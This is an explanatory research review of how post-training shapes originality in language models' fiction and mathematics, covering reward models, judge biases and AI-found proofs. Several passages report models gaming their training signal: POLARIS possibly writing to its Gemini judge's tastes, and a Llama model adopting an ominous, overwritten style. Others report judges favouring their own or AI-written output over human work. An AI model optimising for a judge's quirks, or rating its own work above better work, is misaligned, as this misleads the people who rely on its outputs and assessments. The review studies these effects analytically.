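where $r^{*}$ is its score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the model's five scores, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 early in training. Suppose the five stories average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the human story scores 70. Its weight is 0.8, the same as for one of the model's own stories with a score of 58. Because the human story usually scores higher than the model's, it keeps pulling the model towards better writing even when its own five attempts are about equally good.

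Most of the improvement came from the automatic judge. Reinforcement learning without human stories raised the quality score from 18.5 to 49.7, and adding human stories raised it to 52.1. Human stories made a bigger difference when the model wrote stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, two to three times as long as any in training, where the score was 44.1 with them and 37.7 without. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller difference, between 49.7 and 52.1, could be due to chance.

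These scores came from GPT-5.4 rather than Gemini. It gave its own stories 72.4 and the published human stories 68.7, which is a reason to treat its scores with caution. Human annotators favoured POLARIS less strongly than Gemini did. Gemini's ratings imply that POLARIS would beat the larger Qwen3.5-27B in about 68 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. Two annotators who rated 60 texts without knowing their source preferred POLARIS in 35 per cent of comparisons and the larger model in 32.5 per cent, with the rest tied. The prompts were different and some of the annotators' texts weren't fiction, which could explain some of the difference. But Gemini also provided the reward in training, so POLARIS may have learned to write what Gemini in particular rates highly.

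The annotators did find POLARIS's writing clearly better than the original Qwen3.5-9B's. They praised its voice and its commitment to an idea, but complained of contradictory details and language that tried too hard. In one story, a hacker on a first date thinks about the other person in terms of firewalls and packet loss. One annotator called the story interesting but buried in jargon, and the other got no sense of the date. Rajendhran and colleagues had added "overwrought language" to the list of faults after noticing that models trained on the rubric's strengths produced purple prose.

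### What judges prefer

A judge that shares people's typicality bias, the preference for familiar text among equally good answers, could make stories conventional again. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models and general models can pick the best of four stories written for the same prompt. The test used 1,133 sets of four stories, and random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

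| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model | 14.9% |
| WQRM, a reward model | 24.0% |
| ArmoRM, the best existing reward model tested | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| StoryReward-Qwen, trained on stories | 75.0% |

Four of the eight existing reward models did worse than chance, which means they tended to score the wrong stories higher. Existing judges also did much worse when the right answer was a human story and the other three stories came from models. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to favour AI writing, which would push a model in training towards the style that models already have.

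The right answers are open to question, however. For most sets, four language models voted and people checked the result, choosing the answer themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. The sets with human stories used posts from Reddit and counted the human story as the best. A judge that prefers Gemini's story to a Reddit user's may not be wrong, since the general readers in the study of famous authors also tended to prefer the models' prose. A single right answer also hides disagreement among readers, and reward models tend to fail where readers disagree.

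Training Qwen3-8B on about 100,000 pairs of stories produced the judge StoryReward-Qwen and raised accuracy from 53.5 to 75.0 per cent. Only about 6,000 of those pairs reflected how many people had read or recommended each story. In another 30,000, the better story was written by a human and the worse one was a copy that a model had damaged, for example by changing its ending. In more than half of the pairs, a language model chose the better story, so the new judge may have learned other models' preferences as well as readers'. But when human annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, the judge's choice ranked below those of rival reward models in fewer than 30 per cent of cases.

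Damani and colleagues trained a Llama model by rewarding it whenever Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred its story to a human one. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human stories, and 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with almost none. Training made the judge's preferences the model's usual style. Those preferences weren't quite for typical writing, since most people who answered these prompts didn't write ominous stories.

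Their remedy adds a second network, the *discriminator*, which learns to tell human stories from the model's. It sees only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone, because with full texts it relied too much on length. The model's reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the judge prefers the model's story}] \times D$$

where the first factor is 1 or 0 and $D$ is the probability, according to the discriminator, that a person wrote the story. If a share $\rho$ of human stories and a share $\pi$ of the model's have some feature, a perfect discriminator that saw only this feature would give

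$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

When 10 per cent of human stories and 50 per cent of the model's are ominous, an ominous story that the judge favours earns a reward of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A favoured story that isn't ominous earns 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. Once the model's share has fallen to 10 per cent, both kinds earn 0.5, and the reward no longer pushes the model away from ominous stories. A habit therefore earns a lower reward as it becomes more common, which doesn't happen when the judge alone sets the reward.

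Training with this reward raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Training on the judge's preference alone did slightly better but produced the least varied stories of any method tested. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the variety but lost much of the improvement in quality. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty compares models one token at a time, and a story can follow the old model's wording closely but have a quite different shape.

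Aiming to match human stories encourages variety but not originality, because the formula for $D$ gives no credit to an idea that appears in no human story (its $\rho$ is 0), however highly the judge rates it. The results may also overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-5.5 measured variety by labelling features such as genre, tone and pacing, which overlap with what the discriminator saw. The model is still a weak writer, since its stories lose to Reddit users' stories almost four times in five.

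### What companies say about their own models

Little of this work describes commercial products. Most of the researchers behind *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* work at Apple, and one of the four behind POLARIS works at Google DeepMind, but both projects used small models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* has headings for improvements in professional work, factuality, coding, computer use and collaboration style, but no separate heading for fiction. This is weak evidence about how OpenAI trains its models to write, because a product announcement lists what the company wants to sell.

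## New mathematics from trained models

Companies publish little about how they train models to write fiction, but in 2026 they published a lot of mathematics their models had produced. A proof of a famous open problem has to contain something nobody had managed before, so if post-training left models able only to repeat what is typical, they shouldn't be able to write one.

Trained models have now written many new proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal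 models to prove a generalised version of it in November. The computer-checkable proof has 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

djbinder found no support for the view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement. A computer can sometimes find one by trying an enormous number of cases, so a large share of counterexamples might have suggested that the models succeeded through brute search and not through ideas. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Finding a counterexample can also take imagination. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances, and Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used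 ideas from a distant field.

### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and many rules, each linking two variables. Once one variable in a rule has a value, only one value of the other satisfies the rule. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing a value for one variable determines the values of those linked to it. But Khot conjectured that, unless P = NP (which few experts believe), no efficient method can reliably tell a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold from one in which hardly any can. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that if Khot is right and P ≠ NP, then for many optimisation problems no efficient method can do even slightly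 better than a standard approximation method.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture for years. Proofs in this area usually encode each variable's value as a long string of bits, so that checking a few bits can show whether the string is valid. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some crazy recursive construction".

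This was a first reaction, sent by text message on the night of the release, but few people were better placed to recognise a familiar idea. Moshkovitz was less impressed with the writing, which was so bad that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. The construction was original and correct, but Moshkovitz thought a proof with a more natural code might still exist, which mathematicians might prefer.

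Other results in the release varied in originality. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't define the whole numbers within the fractions in the way the usual argument required, and the model found an argument that doesn't need the definition. Leech and colleagues were less sure about the originality of a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, released the same day. That paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

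Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) records that the mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks in the release. The trick replaces a curved space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The model had used it, along with two papers that relied on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He still called the solutions "deeply creative". Much human mathematics also comes from using a known tool where nobody had thought to use it.

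### What a proof checker rewards

Many of the 372 results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean accepts any proof whose steps all follow, however bizarre the argument, so it doesn't have the typicality bias that human raters have. Left to Solve, a website that offers 57,410 open problems to anyone's AI agents, also uses a proof checker instead of a person to check solutions.

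On an open problem this helps unusual ideas a great deal, because experts have usually tried the obvious ones and failed. Take a model that tries the standard approach 99 per cent of the time and an odd one 1 per cent of the time. The standard approach never works, and the odd one works one time in ten, so one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the RLHF solution with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct proof by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000:

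$$\frac{0.001 \times 22{,}000}{0.001 \times 22{,}000 + 0.999} \approx 0.96$$

The ideal model would then produce the odd but correct proof 96 per cent of the time. A conventional story, however, is usually acceptable, so it earns a good score and training does not push the model to look for a less conventional one.

The incentive to try unusual ideas is weaker in ordinary training, where developers mostly use problems with known answers. The standard approach often solves these problems, and a checker gives no extra reward for a second, more unusual solution. GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on one of two answers even though a program rewarded both equally. Using a checker keeps training from penalizing an idea for being unusual, but it favors unusual ideas only on problems where the usual ones fail.

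It also measures only whether a proof is correct. That may be one reason Moshkovitz found a proof with a Lean certificate so hard to read.

### Ten thousand agents and a disputed method

A checker also makes it cheap to fail. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and nobody has to read the failures. The attempts must differ, however. If they amounted to only ten different ones, each repeated a thousand times, the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. Mode collapse would therefore make success much less likely here, unless the developers supplied the variety by giving each agent a different route to try.

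OpenAI searched on this scale for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a Lean-checked proof that they can, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for one agent if all of them ran throughout.

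Who had the idea is in dispute. *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of using leaked details of their research. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, also written with a lot of help from AI, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force.

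None of this affects whether OpenAI's proof is correct, but it does affect how much evidence the proof gives of the agents' originality. The agents carried out a very difficult plan, and if they found the method themselves rather than getting it from people, they invented the plan too. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show where the method came from.

The same uncertainty affects many announced successes. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies often don't disclose their failures, their costs or how much mathematicians guided the model, and that part of a solution may already be in the literature. So they gave five models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the others none. This test controls for failures, costs and human guidance, but not for overlap with the literature.

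OpenAI's October release addressed some of these concerns. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so its 372 results are a success rate of about 9 per cent. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI attributed most of the results to a single prompt given to a single agent. OpenAI states in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the idea behind each of the others was already in the prompt.

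### Can reinforcement learning find new solutions?

OpenAI has not published how it trained this model, and Anthropic has not published how it trained the models behind the Riemann proof. The models answer requests and write papers, so they have almost certainly had some post-training. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of it aimed at helpfulness or harmlessness, how much used a proof checker, or what the base models could have done. The proofs show that a trained model can produce original mathematics, but not whether its training helped or whether a differently trained model would have found more.

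Smaller open models allow that comparison. The best-known one is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested base models and their RLVR-trained versions on the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with many attempts, often hundreds.

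An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, and the table gives each model's chance of solving each kind of problem.

| Model | Easy, per attempt | Hard, per attempt | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on the easy problems but has nearly eliminated the rare approach that solved the hard ones. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that RLVR selected among existing solutions rather than creating new ones. Most of their tests applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as in Olmo 3's RL-Zero path, so narrow SFT examples can't explain the loss of rare approaches. By contrast,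 training on a stronger model's answers did enable a model to solve new problems.

One objection is that a base model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, a competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems even with many attempts. But luck is unlikely to fully explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning in some of the base models' solutions to hard problems, and the base models also caught up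 on programming tasks, where a guess rarely passes the tests.

Others thought the training had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions, using a KL penalty and a reference model that they periodically replaced. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model solved no more problems over many attempts than the original, or even fewer. However, the original had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it was not a base model.

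So reinforcement learning can lead a model to new solutions, at least with long and varied training, but it can also remove rare ones. It is unknown which effect is larger in the models that proved the famous conjectures.

### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work, such as analysing a data centre. Epoch AI's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent.

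On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Readers find similar faults in models' stories. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, just as many automatic judges of writing favour AI stories over human ones. This preference makes a model less likely to discard its first draft, but if it submits a faulty proof to Lean, the software rejects it immediately.

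The lack of a checker is a plausible reason for the difference, but its effect can't be separated from other differences between the cases. Epoch AI tested released models, while the October proofs and the Riemann proof came from internal ones. Choosing what to investigate and deciding which findings matter may also require a different skill from solving a problem someone else has stated precisely.

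Fiction is further still from a Lean proof, since an idea strange enough to solve an open problem might only confuse a reader. A model could also be inventive in one field and repetitive in the other. The direct test would be to ask the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture for a story a thousand times and count how often the same characters, such as lighthouse keepers, recur.
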